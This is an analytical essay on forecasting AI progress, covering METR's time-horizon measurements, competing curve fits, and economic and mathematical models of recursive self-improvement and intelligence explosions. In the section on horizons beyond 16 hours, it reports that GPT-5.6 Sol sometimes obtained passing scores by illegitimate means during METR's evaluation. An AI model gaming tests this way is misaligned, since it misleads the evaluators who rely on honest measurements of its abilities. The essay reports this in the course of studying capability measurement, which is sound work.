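In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure, which had penalised steep success curves (METR, 2026). The penalty made the fitted curves slightly too shallow, and for strong models a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less. A 20% fall is about a third of a doubling, or about a month of progress at the pace since 2024.

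### How accurate the horizons are

The research note also shows that better results can lower the estimated 50% horizon. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from twelve hours to nine, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled. The logistic curve predicts that a strong model will almost never fail a very short task, so a few careless failures on such tasks make the fitted curve shallower. Without those failures, the curve falls more steeply and crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

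A handful of tasks can have a similarly large effect. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of five tasks in machine-learning research. The original suite had even fewer tasks. *How to game the METR plot*, a December 2025 post on the online forum LessWrong, points out that only 14 of them were between one and four hours long, the range in which AI horizons grew in 2025.

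The human times are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of individual times are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. When times are noisy, the longest ones are likely to be overestimates, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. When METR tried to remove this effect, Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 25 to 40% under the usual kind of curve, though METR cautions against relying on those figures.

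The doubling times are less sensitive than the horizons to errors in the human times. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) estimates how uncertainty in the human times affects the trend. A systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. Doubling every horizon would raise the curve on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope, but an error that grows with task length would change the slope. For example, METR might have given harder tasks to better engineers, who finished them faster than a typical professional would. The longest horizons would then be too short, and the true doubling time would be shorter than the published one. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

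### Why the doubling times shrink

Doubling times of 197, 131 and 89 days look like the approach to a singularity, since the doubling time in hyperbolic growth falls linearly to zero. If each value is placed at the middle of its period, a line through the first and third values reaches zero around the end of 2026. A line through the second and third reaches zero at the beginning of 2026, about when METR published the table.

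A single break can produce much the same pattern. Suppose horizons had doubled every 275 days until the end of 2023 and every 89 days from then on. Exponentials fitted to evenly spaced measurements starting in 2019, 2023 and 2024 would give doubling times of about 196, 109 and 89 days. Later starting dates leave out more of the slow period, so the doubling times shrink even though the pace has been constant since the break. METR's data also contain a flat stretch in 2023, when the March and November versions of GPT-4 had nearly the same horizon, about three and a half minutes. A fit that starts in 2023 includes this stretch, while a fit that starts in 2024 leaves it out.

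Some of the apparent acceleration comes from the change in tasks. The new suite lowered the horizons of the two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57% and raised those of GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 by 55% and 11%. This shortened the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth, although the AI systems hadn't changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different range of difficulty. Only five of the 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more have measured human times.

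Even with the original tasks, the doubling time falls from 196 days to 109, so the new tasks can't explain all of the change. The speed-up is real, but these doubling times don't show whether it happened once or is still going on.

### A sigmoid that later models overtook

In its 2025 paper, METR compared an exponential with a straight line and a hyperbola and found that the exponential fitted much better, with an R² of 0.98. As with Kurzweil's double exponential, an R² this high doesn't rule out acceleration. METR rejects a logistic trend because it sees no slowdown and because small changes in early data lead to very different ceilings. This sensitivity makes any fitted ceiling unreliable, but it doesn't show that horizons have no ceiling.

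Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that the data support a plateau about as well as they support an exponential. They fitted a sigmoid to the horizons of 15 leading models, the latest being GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from November 2025. The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

In METR's original data, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025 and Grok 4 had one of 109 minutes in July. These horizons are near the single sigmoid's inflection point, which is at half its ceiling, so the fitted ceiling must be around three to four hours. Opus 4.5 had already reached 4.8 hours on the original tasks, though its interval extended below two hours. Opus 4.6 then reached 12 hours, or 7 on the private tasks alone. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the interval for Anthropic's next leading model, Claude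 Mythos Preview, begins at 8.5 hours. Horizons on the two suites aren't strictly comparable, but the new tasks raised no retested model's horizon by more than 55%, so the single sigmoid still failed within months.

The sigmoid's close fit to past data was partly a result of how Ge and colleagues measured error. They scored curves by squared error in the horizons themselves, and the sigmoid's typical error was about 5 minutes, compared with 18 for METR's exponential. But METR had fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons, which minimises percentage errors. A 10% error is 17 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and half a minute for GPT-4, so a score in minutes depends mostly on the last few models. Ge and colleagues fitted the sigmoid to minimise that same score, and they acknowledge that the comparison is unfair.

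Their second model is more interesting because it includes a cause. Since OpenAI's o1 in September 2024, developers have trained models to reason step by step before answering. Ge and colleagues treat this as a separate technology that multiplies the ability of the underlying model:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Base and reasoning ability each follow a logistic curve over time. The fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning.

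Ge and colleagues prove a theorem about a simpler version of the model, without the "1 +" in the formula, in which capability is the product of several logistic curves with evenly spaced inflection points. This product grows exponentially at first, then more and more slowly, and finally levels off. Its growth rate is the sum of the curves' growth rates, each of which can only fall, so its doubling time can't shrink. In the fitted model the growth rate can rise, because the "1 +" means that reasoning contributes almost nothing until it becomes large compared with 1.

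The two-part model and METR's exponential give similar values until about 3 July 2026, when the two-part model begins to level off. Before then, both sets of values were too low. Doubling GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173-minute horizon every seven months gives just under four hours for February 2026, about a third of Opus 4.6's horizon and little more than half of its horizon on private tasks. The later plateau is harder to check, because by July METR's tasks were too easy to measure the best models' horizons.

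Ge and colleagues present the model as a plausible alternative and don't claim to have refuted METR. They say that growth will continue if there is another breakthrough as big as reasoning, and that only knowledge of the field can settle whether there will be one.

### A hyperbola fitted on a different scale

An argument on LessWrong turned on a similar mismatch of errors. After GPT-5 came out in August 2025, one contributor fitted METR's horizons with an exponential and with hyperbolas of the form:

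H = A / (T − t)^q

A hyperbola with q = 2, which corresponds to an exponent a of 1.5 in the growth equation, had a total squared error of 0.21, compared with 1.29 for the exponential. The contributor concluded that a singularity might be near.

Another contributor read the published code and found that it fitted the hyperbola to the horizons but the exponential to their logarithms. When he fitted both curves to the horizons, the exponential's error fell to 0.11, about half the hyperbola's. The exponential also fitted much better when he used the logarithms for both. The first contributor acknowledged the mistake and corrected his post.

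The corrected comparison didn't establish that the trend was exponential either. A double exponential looked almost the same as the exponential over the years with data and had nearly the same error, and an S-shaped curve with more parameters had a slightly lower error. The double exponential predicts much faster growth than the exponential, while the S-shaped curve predicts much slower growth. The exchange also predates Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, so it can't show whether a hyperbola would fit better now.

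### What a longer horizon means

All these fits assume that each doubling of the horizon represents the same amount of progress, however long the horizon already is. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption with METR's data on 26 AI systems.

Nguyen and Fithian apply item-response theory, a set of statistical methods that test designers use to estimate students' ability and the difficulty of questions from the same answers. They infer each task's difficulty for AI from the successes and failures of all the systems. They use a flexible curve to relate this difficulty to the time humans take to do the task, whereas METR's method assumes that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of that time.

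The curve is close to a straight line except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat, so a 30-minute task in METR's suite is hardly more difficult for AI than a 2-minute one. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The flexible curve also predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than METR's method did, mostly because it was more accurate for systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

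Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth in METR's chart. METR's horizons match their estimates of the systems' abilities almost perfectly once those estimates are rescaled, with an R² of 0.996, and match them better than the horizons from Nguyen and Fithian's own method do. Because of its straight-line assumption, METR's chart seems to measure general ability on these tasks, expressed in hours. That makes the steady trend more credible as a record of progress, but it weakens the case for reading the hours as task lengths.

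### The same progress as a straight line

The Epoch Capabilities Index is also based on item-response theory, but its points don't correspond to minutes or any other outside unit. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen roughly linearly since 2024, by about 14 to 15 points a year. METR's time horizons grew many times longer over the same period.

The two trends are compatible. If every few points on the index double the horizon, steady growth in points is exponential growth in hours:

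H = H₀ × 2^((E − E₀)/s)

E is the index score and s is the number of points per doubling of the time horizon. At 14 to 15 points a year, s is about 5 if horizons double every 131 days and about 3.5 if they double every 89. Forecasters can therefore describe the same systems' progress as linear or exponential, depending on whether they measure it in index points or hours. Relabelling the scale can straighten any steadily rising curve, so "exponential" is informative only if the units mean something on their own. Hours of human work meet that condition, despite the flat region that Nguyen and Fithian found.

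A change of pace is visible on both scales, because a steeper line on the index corresponds to a shorter doubling time for the horizon. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found such a change in November 2026. On Anthropic's version of the index, the scores of the company's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. (METR attributes most of the speed-up to AI's own contribution to research.)

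The interpretation depends on which models are included. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone could show a single jump at Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after it. He thinks the unreleased models rule this out. Even so, a broken exponential would produce two different slopes, whereas a hyperbola needs the slope to keep rising.

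### An infinite horizon without infinite skill

A horizon can become infinite while success rates change only modestly. METR's curve gives a finite horizon because success eventually falls below 50% as tasks get longer. If success levelled off at 80% instead, it would never fall to 50%, and the horizon would be infinite.

Skilled people, given enough time, complete most long projects that people undertake. Even an AI system that failed as often as they do at every task length could therefore have an infinite time horizon.

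The table shows how such a system might develop. It always succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks, while β falls by 0.1 a year.

| Year | β | Success on 100-hour tasks | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 20% | 10 hours |
| 1 | 0.5 | 29% | 16 hours |
| 2 | 0.4 | 39% | 32 hours |
| 3 | 0.3 | 50% | 102 hours |
| 4 | 0.2 | 61% | 1,024 hours |
| 5 | 0.1 | 72% | about a million hours |
| 6 | 0 | 80% | infinite |

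Success on 100-hour tasks rises by about ten percentage points a year, with no sudden change in year 6. The horizon goes to infinity that year because it equals 4^(1/β) hours and β falls to zero. This singularity results from the choice of measure, just as output per dollar becomes infinite when a cost falls to zero. Reaching human reliability on projects of any length would still be an enormous change, and it might well count as a technological singularity in one of the looser senses.

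METR's data so far give little reason to think β is approaching zero. When METR compared ways of fitting the success curves, using the same β for all AI models gave the best predictions for tasks left out of the fit. With β fixed above zero, a horizon can be infinite only if success is certain at every task length.

Noise can also produce an infinite horizon. METR fitted a curve to Opus 4.6's results that didn't have to keep falling as tasks got longer. When it added random errors to the human completion times, in some cases the curve never fell to 50%.

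### Beyond 16 hours

METR's suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, and METR (2026) described it as nearly saturated in February 2026. In May, METR estimated Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, and noted on its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Only five tasks are that long, so the height of the fitted curve at that length depends more on its assumed shape than on observed successes and failures.

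In June, cheating made the measurement still harder. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes obtained a passing score by illegitimate means, and METR (2026) calculated its horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

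METR doesn't consider any of these values robust. The highest is at least 23 times the lowest, which is more than four and a half doublings, or about 20 months of progress at the pace since 2023. A forecaster would see the levelling-off that Ge and colleagues predicted if the latest point on the chart were 11.3 hours, but the same chart would seem to support a hyperbola if that point were 270 hours.

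METR released a new suite on 20 November 2026 that includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review, some capabilities are still growing exponentially. This is evidence against a general plateau in mid-2026. But the systems did worse on tasks that require judgement. METR asked them to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The systems were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

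Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why human time and difficulty should be related in the same way for tasks of several days or weeks as for the present tasks. If there is another range where difficulty barely increases with human time, horizons could rise rapidly while ability grows at its usual pace, and they would stall where difficulty increases steeply.

Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of tasks AI completed with 80% success in OpenAI's own work grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted. METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR has found that AI does worse on messier work. However, the OpenAI data cover only four months at one company, and employees may give AI harder work as it improves, which would hold down the measured success rate even as capability rose.

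## Models of AI that speeds up AI research

METR's trend can't show how fast progress will be once AI systems do most of the research on AI. Some forecasters therefore start from a mechanism instead of a fitted curve: better AI does better research, which produces still better AI. The mathematician I. J. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" in 1965, and many researchers now call the process recursive self-improvement. Two economists complain in METR's *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that conflicting definitions of this term have caused much confusion. Adoption matters more in this case than in the earlier ones, because customers' payments can fund the research and the computers it runs on.

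### Moravec's equations

Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, models the mechanism with two quantities, world knowledge W and computer speed V. Each unit of knowledge multiplies speed by a constant factor, so V = e^W. If people do all the research at a constant pace, W grows linearly and V grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers do all the research at a rate proportional to their speed, V becomes infinite in a finite time.

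In the version that Moravec considers most realistic, people keep working at the same pace and computers add to their work:

dW/dt = 1 + V, which gives dV/dt = V(1 + V)

Moravec's equation is the logistic equation with a plus sign in place of the minus. When V is 0.01, its relative growth rate is 1.01 under Moravec's equation and 0.99 under a logistic with a ceiling of 1. From there, the logistic curve reaches its inflection point after 4.60 units of time, and Moravec's curve goes to infinity after 4.62. The two curves would be very hard to tell apart from early data.

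Moravec thought V = e^W was too optimistic because new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete, so he tried weaker assumptions. With V = W, growth is only exponential. But if the power of each computer and the number of computers both rise in proportion to knowledge, then V = W². With people still contributing, this gives W = tan t, which goes to infinity at about t = 1.57.

This singularity depends on growth in the number of computers, which behaves more like an adoption curve than a capability curve. If the number stops growing when W reaches 10 but each computer keeps improving, W grows exponentially from then on and is only about 27 at t = 1.57.

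In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (2003) used the growth equation dx/dt = x^a and was surprised that setting the exponent a to 2 was enough to produce a singularity.

Kurzweil preferred a model in which W grows in proportion to W log W, which produces his double exponential. Ord recounts that Kurzweil defended this model in a 2003 exchange with Moravec and the writer Vernor Vinge. In the *Singularity is Near Appendix*, Kurzweil argues against infinite knowledge on the grounds that matter and energy seem to be finite. But a double exponential would also outgrow any finite supply of matter and energy before long.

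Moravec explored the border between the two positions. Multiplying x(1 + log x) by a slower logarithmic factor gives a triple exponential, which is still finite at every date. Raising that last factor to any power above 1 produces a singularity again. The two men's disagreement therefore depended on a difference in the growth law that no measurement of knowledge could detect.

### How long one round of improvement takes

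Ord gives a general test for a singularity. If capability A grows at a rate f(A), a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times from the present level to infinity gives:

time to infinity = ∫ dA/f(A)

If the integral is finite, the singularity occurs after a finite time. But the equation assumes that every tiny gain immediately speeds up the next one, whereas an AI company has to finish a better system before that system can help build its successor. Ord calls the length of one such round the generation time.

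Suppose A starts at 1 and each round adds A² to it. Under the continuous version of this rule, dA/dt = A², A reaches infinity after one year. If each round takes a year, A instead grows from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million in five years. This growth is roughly double exponential, but A stays finite at every date because only finitely many rounds fit into a finite time and each adds a finite amount.

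According to Ord's theorem, a singularity needs both of the following:

- the generation times shrink fast enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite time;
- capability rises without limit over those rounds.

Meeting one condition by a wide margin can't make up for failing the other. If the nth round takes 1/n years, there is no singularity, however much capability grows in each round. If it takes 1/n^1.01 years, there is one, even if the nth round adds only 1/n to capability. Ord takes a simple example of shrinking rounds from the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff. If digital researchers double the speed of computers in two years, they then work twice as fast and need one year for the next doubling, then six months, and so on, so that computers become infinitely fast after four years.

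Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI can redesign its scaffold (the software around a model that lets it use tools) in seconds, but this changes little if the model stays the same. Better methods for a model's main training run take months to develop, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades.

Suppose each round of improvement makes AI 50% more capable, the first round takes 12 months and each later round is 20% shorter than the one before. Without a minimum length, infinitely many rounds fit into five years, and the model reaches a singularity. If no round can take less than a month, the rounds stop getting shorter after 56 months, when AI is about 130 times as capable as at the start. After five years it is about 660 times as capable. The doubling time falls from 20 months to 1.7 months and stays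 there, so growth is exponential from then on.

The superexponential growth ends in this example because each round adds the same percentage. If the percentage also rose from round to round, as when each round adds A², growth would remain superexponential, though it still couldn't reach infinity. Ord finds a constant percentage quite plausible. On that assumption, he expects exponential growth at the pace of human research, then a superexponential period while AI shortens the rounds, then a much faster exponential. Finally, he expects growth to slow as capability nears some ceiling, which would make the fast exponential the lower part of a logistic curve.

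Doubling times alone wouldn't reveal such a minimum in advance, and Ord suggests that governments might require AI companies to report their generation times. METR's time horizons are a poor substitute for generation times because they don't measure how fast an AI does research.

The process could still be dangerous. In the example, once the rounds stop shrinking, capability still grows 130-fold each year. Ord notes that even a constant tenfold speed-up, which leaves the shape of the curve unchanged, would produce a decade's worth of progress every year.

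### The threshold in economic models

Recent economic models usually build on an equation by Charles Jones, whose variant of Kremer's population model came up earlier:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

A is technology (here, the efficiency of AI software), L is research effort, and δ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help. It is usually below 1, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If L stays constant, progress is slower than exponential.

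Once AI can do all the research, better software also means more researchers, since the same computers can run more copies. Research effort is then L = CA, where C is the computing power available, and:

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

This is the familiar growth equation with a = 1 + λ − β. With C fixed, there is a singularity if λ is larger than β. Ord points out that the model describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not in intelligence. AI could also do research to make itself smarter, so he regards the model as something like a lower bound.

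Economists can estimate from AI's history which side of the threshold it is on. While efficiency and research effort both grow exponentially, the ratio of their growth rates equals λ/β in the equation. If efficiency has grown faster than effort, the ratio is above 1 and the loop should explode. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made this comparison in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, measuring effort by the number of human researchers, and found that software efficiency had probably grown faster. If so, the first AI systems able to take over AI development might create dramatically better ones within months, without additional computing power.

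That result depends on what counts as research effort. According to *From AGI to ASI*, algorithmic efficiency has risen about threefold a year and the computing used for the largest training runs about fourfold. λ/β would be 1.6, well above the threshold, if effort were measured by the number of researchers and that number had doubled every year, but 0.8 if effort had grown as fast as the computing in those training runs. Experiments use both people and computers, so the actual value may be between the two.

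A small difference in the estimate matters a lot. The table starts on the day AI takes over all the research, when efficiency is growing at a rate of 1.1 a year (roughly a tripling), with computing power fixed and λ = 0.6.

| Years after full automation | β = 0.7 (a = 0.9) | β = 0.6 (a = 1) | β = 0.5 (a = 1.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 17 | 27 | 55 |
| 5 | 80 | 245 | 2,900 |
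| 8 | 550 | 6,600 | 1.6 billion |
| 10 | 1,700 | 60,000 | infinite |

After one year, efficiency differs by only 13% between the first and last columns. In year 8, it doubles every 14 months in the first column and every 28 days in the last. Although growth slows in the first column, software there still becomes 550 times as efficient in eight years.

Better data from the early years wouldn't fully solve the problem. Ord stresses that whether a process reaches infinity depends on returns at every level of capability, including levels nobody has reached. Returns above the threshold today are some evidence for an explosion, but β might rise once researchers have found the easier ideas.

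### Several loops together

AI can also help to design better chips, and better chips can run more AI researchers. Suppose that λ is 0.6 and β is 1 for both software and chips. If only software or only chips improve, a is 0.6, which is well below the threshold, and the loop slows down. But if both improve together, and every gain in either adds to the research effort in both, a rises to 1 + 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 1.2, which is above the threshold and produces a singularity.

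*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of research fields. Growth explodes if technological feedback between fields, combined with economic feedback in which higher output funds more research, overcomes diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and 5% of research in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks don't change the result if task automation advances fast enough.

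The simulation calculates a date from a set of assumptions, including full automation of software research. It doesn't show when, or whether, AI companies will achieve that automation.

Forethought's *Once AI Research Is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* estimates the chance that a loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production, with a higher chance for the three combined. These estimates are based on judgement rather than measurement. Chip production, the loop that seems most likely to sustain itself, requires factories, so a high chance of acceleration doesn't imply that it would be quick.

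### Where customers come in

In the equation for fully automated research, adoption affects progress through C. Better AI attracts customers and investors, whose money buys more computers for research. Suppose C rises with the square root of A, so that a fourfold gain in efficiency doubles the computing available. Research effort then rises as A^1.5. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.7, the values in the first column of the table, a rises from 0.9 to 1.2, and the model now has a singularity after 4.5 years.

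If the market becomes saturated when computing power has grown tenfold, it does so after 2.7 years. By then, efficiency has risen 100-fold and its doubling time has shrunk from 7.6 months to 3 months. C then stays constant and a returns to 0.9. On the date when the singularity would otherwise have occurred, efficiency is about 5,800 times its starting value and its doubling time has lengthened to 4.5 months. Saturation therefore prevents the singularity but does not cap capability. If β were 0.5, a would stay above 1 even without new money, and saturation would only delay the singularity.

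An adoption curve therefore matters a great deal as evidence about a singularity if the loop needs customers' money to stay above the threshold, but much less if the software loop can sustain itself. A forecaster needs to know which case applies before using the curve.

Rising investment accounts for a large part of the current growth in "effective compute". *From AGI to ASI* calculates this growth by multiplying three yearly factors: 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for higher investment and 3 for better algorithms. The result is about 11-fold growth a year, which the report rounds down to ten. Like Anthropic's revenue, investment can't outgrow the world economy for long. If it stopped rising, the other two factors would still give 4.5-fold growth a year, and the doubling time would lengthen from 3.4 to 5.5 months. This slowdown would have a financial cause and wouldn't be evidence about the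 limits of AI.

### Too many researchers at once

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, objects to the assumption that more researchers always help. In the standard equation, λ stays the same however large L becomes, so enough researchers could achieve any amount of progress in any amount of time. Trammell gives the example of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, build and test each improvement before starting the next.

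He therefore lets effective research effort depend on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the methods for dividing up their work and putting the results together. Software that coordinates a team of AI agents is one such method. There are three possible outcomes:

- If these methods improve at least as fast as research effort grows, the usual result holds.
- If they improve more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, there is still an explosion, but a slower one.
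- If they improve only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it rise indefinitely.

Trammell agrees that the loop won't explode if software has historically improved more slowly than research effort has grown. But faster improvement, which Eth and Davidson found, isn't enough to predict an explosion. A shortage of researchers probably hid the other limit in the past, so the historical data contain little information about it.

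His argument is similar to Ord's, although they have different starting points. Training runs and experiments contain steps that have to wait for earlier steps. Faster chips would shorten each experiment, but more computers only allow more experiments to run at once.

### Whether the loop is running

Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that the feedback was not yet strong enough to sustain itself. Such a loop can still make research much faster. If a 10% speed-up in research leads to AI that adds another 5%, which leads to another 2.5%, and so on, the total speed-up is 20%. If each addition were nine-tenths of the last instead of half, the total would be 100%, and research would level off at twice its original speed.

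Anthropic measured its own progress and found no sustained doubling of its pace. METR later estimated a 1.9-fold speed-up for Anthropic's models and attributed most of it to AI, so AI does seem to be speeding up AI research. But a feedback loop below the threshold would also produce a single rise to a faster pace.

Anthropic also publishes an index of how much of its AI research Claude leads. The index is again self-reported, and it measures adoption inside one company. It can't exceed 100%, and it doesn't measure how much faster the research goes.

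A simple calculation shows how loosely the two are connected. If AI did a share s of the work in no time and people did the rest at their old speed, research would be 1/(1 − s) times as fast:

| Share of work done by AI | Speed-up if AI needs no time | Speed-up if AI works ten times as fast as people |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.8 |
| 90% | 10 | 5.3 |
| 99% | 100 | 9.2 |
| 100% | infinite | 10 |

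The value in the middle column is infinite because the denominator again falls to zero. The right-hand column includes the time that AI needs, so its value stays finite. Even then, going from 50% to 100% brings much more of the benefit than going from 0% to 50%.

Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, describes an OpenAI chart of what its median researcher spends on coding agents. Spending was near zero in February 2026, about $150 a day in June and roughly $600 a day by late August. Most of the rise after June happened within weeks, and Willison guesses that employees had just gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, the jump shows researchers adopting one new model. Spending is also an input to research, so it could rise fourfold while results rise much less, as in Demirer and colleagues' data on code and releases.

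### Will the feedback get stronger?

The best reason to expect stronger feedback is that people still do part of the work and limit its overall speed, so weak feedback today is poor evidence about what would happen after full automation. Trammell, despite his objection, expects automation to speed up innovation greatly. New copies of an AI can start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and can share code and experimental records. He also expects AI systems to get better at choosing research projects much more quickly than people can. The feedback loops through chips and revenue have also barely begun to work together, at least compared with what the models assume.

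Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues the opposite. It predicts that models will become central to AI development, but that adding agents and computing power will bring more repetition and waste, and that progress will look closer to linear than exponential in hindsight. Copies of one model share the same biases, which makes this outcome more likely. Trammell remarks that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr, though he thinks developers can eventually make AI teams more diverse than human ones.

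*RSI Is the New AGI* collects other doubts about Anthropic's account of AI-driven progress. Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, points to shortages of data and computing power. Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School sees both sincere belief and "some marketing" in the account. Anthropic's commercial interest in the claim is a reason to want outside measurements, but it doesn't make the claim false.

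Both sides are guessing at how much an extra AI researcher adds when there are already very many, and Trammell says hardly anyone has studied this. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, for a fixed length of time. The experiment would show the group size at which additional agents mostly duplicate each other's work, and whether better coordination tools increase that size. The time limit matters because ideas would also get harder to find over a longer period, and the researchers couldn't tell whether that or duplicated work had slowed progress.
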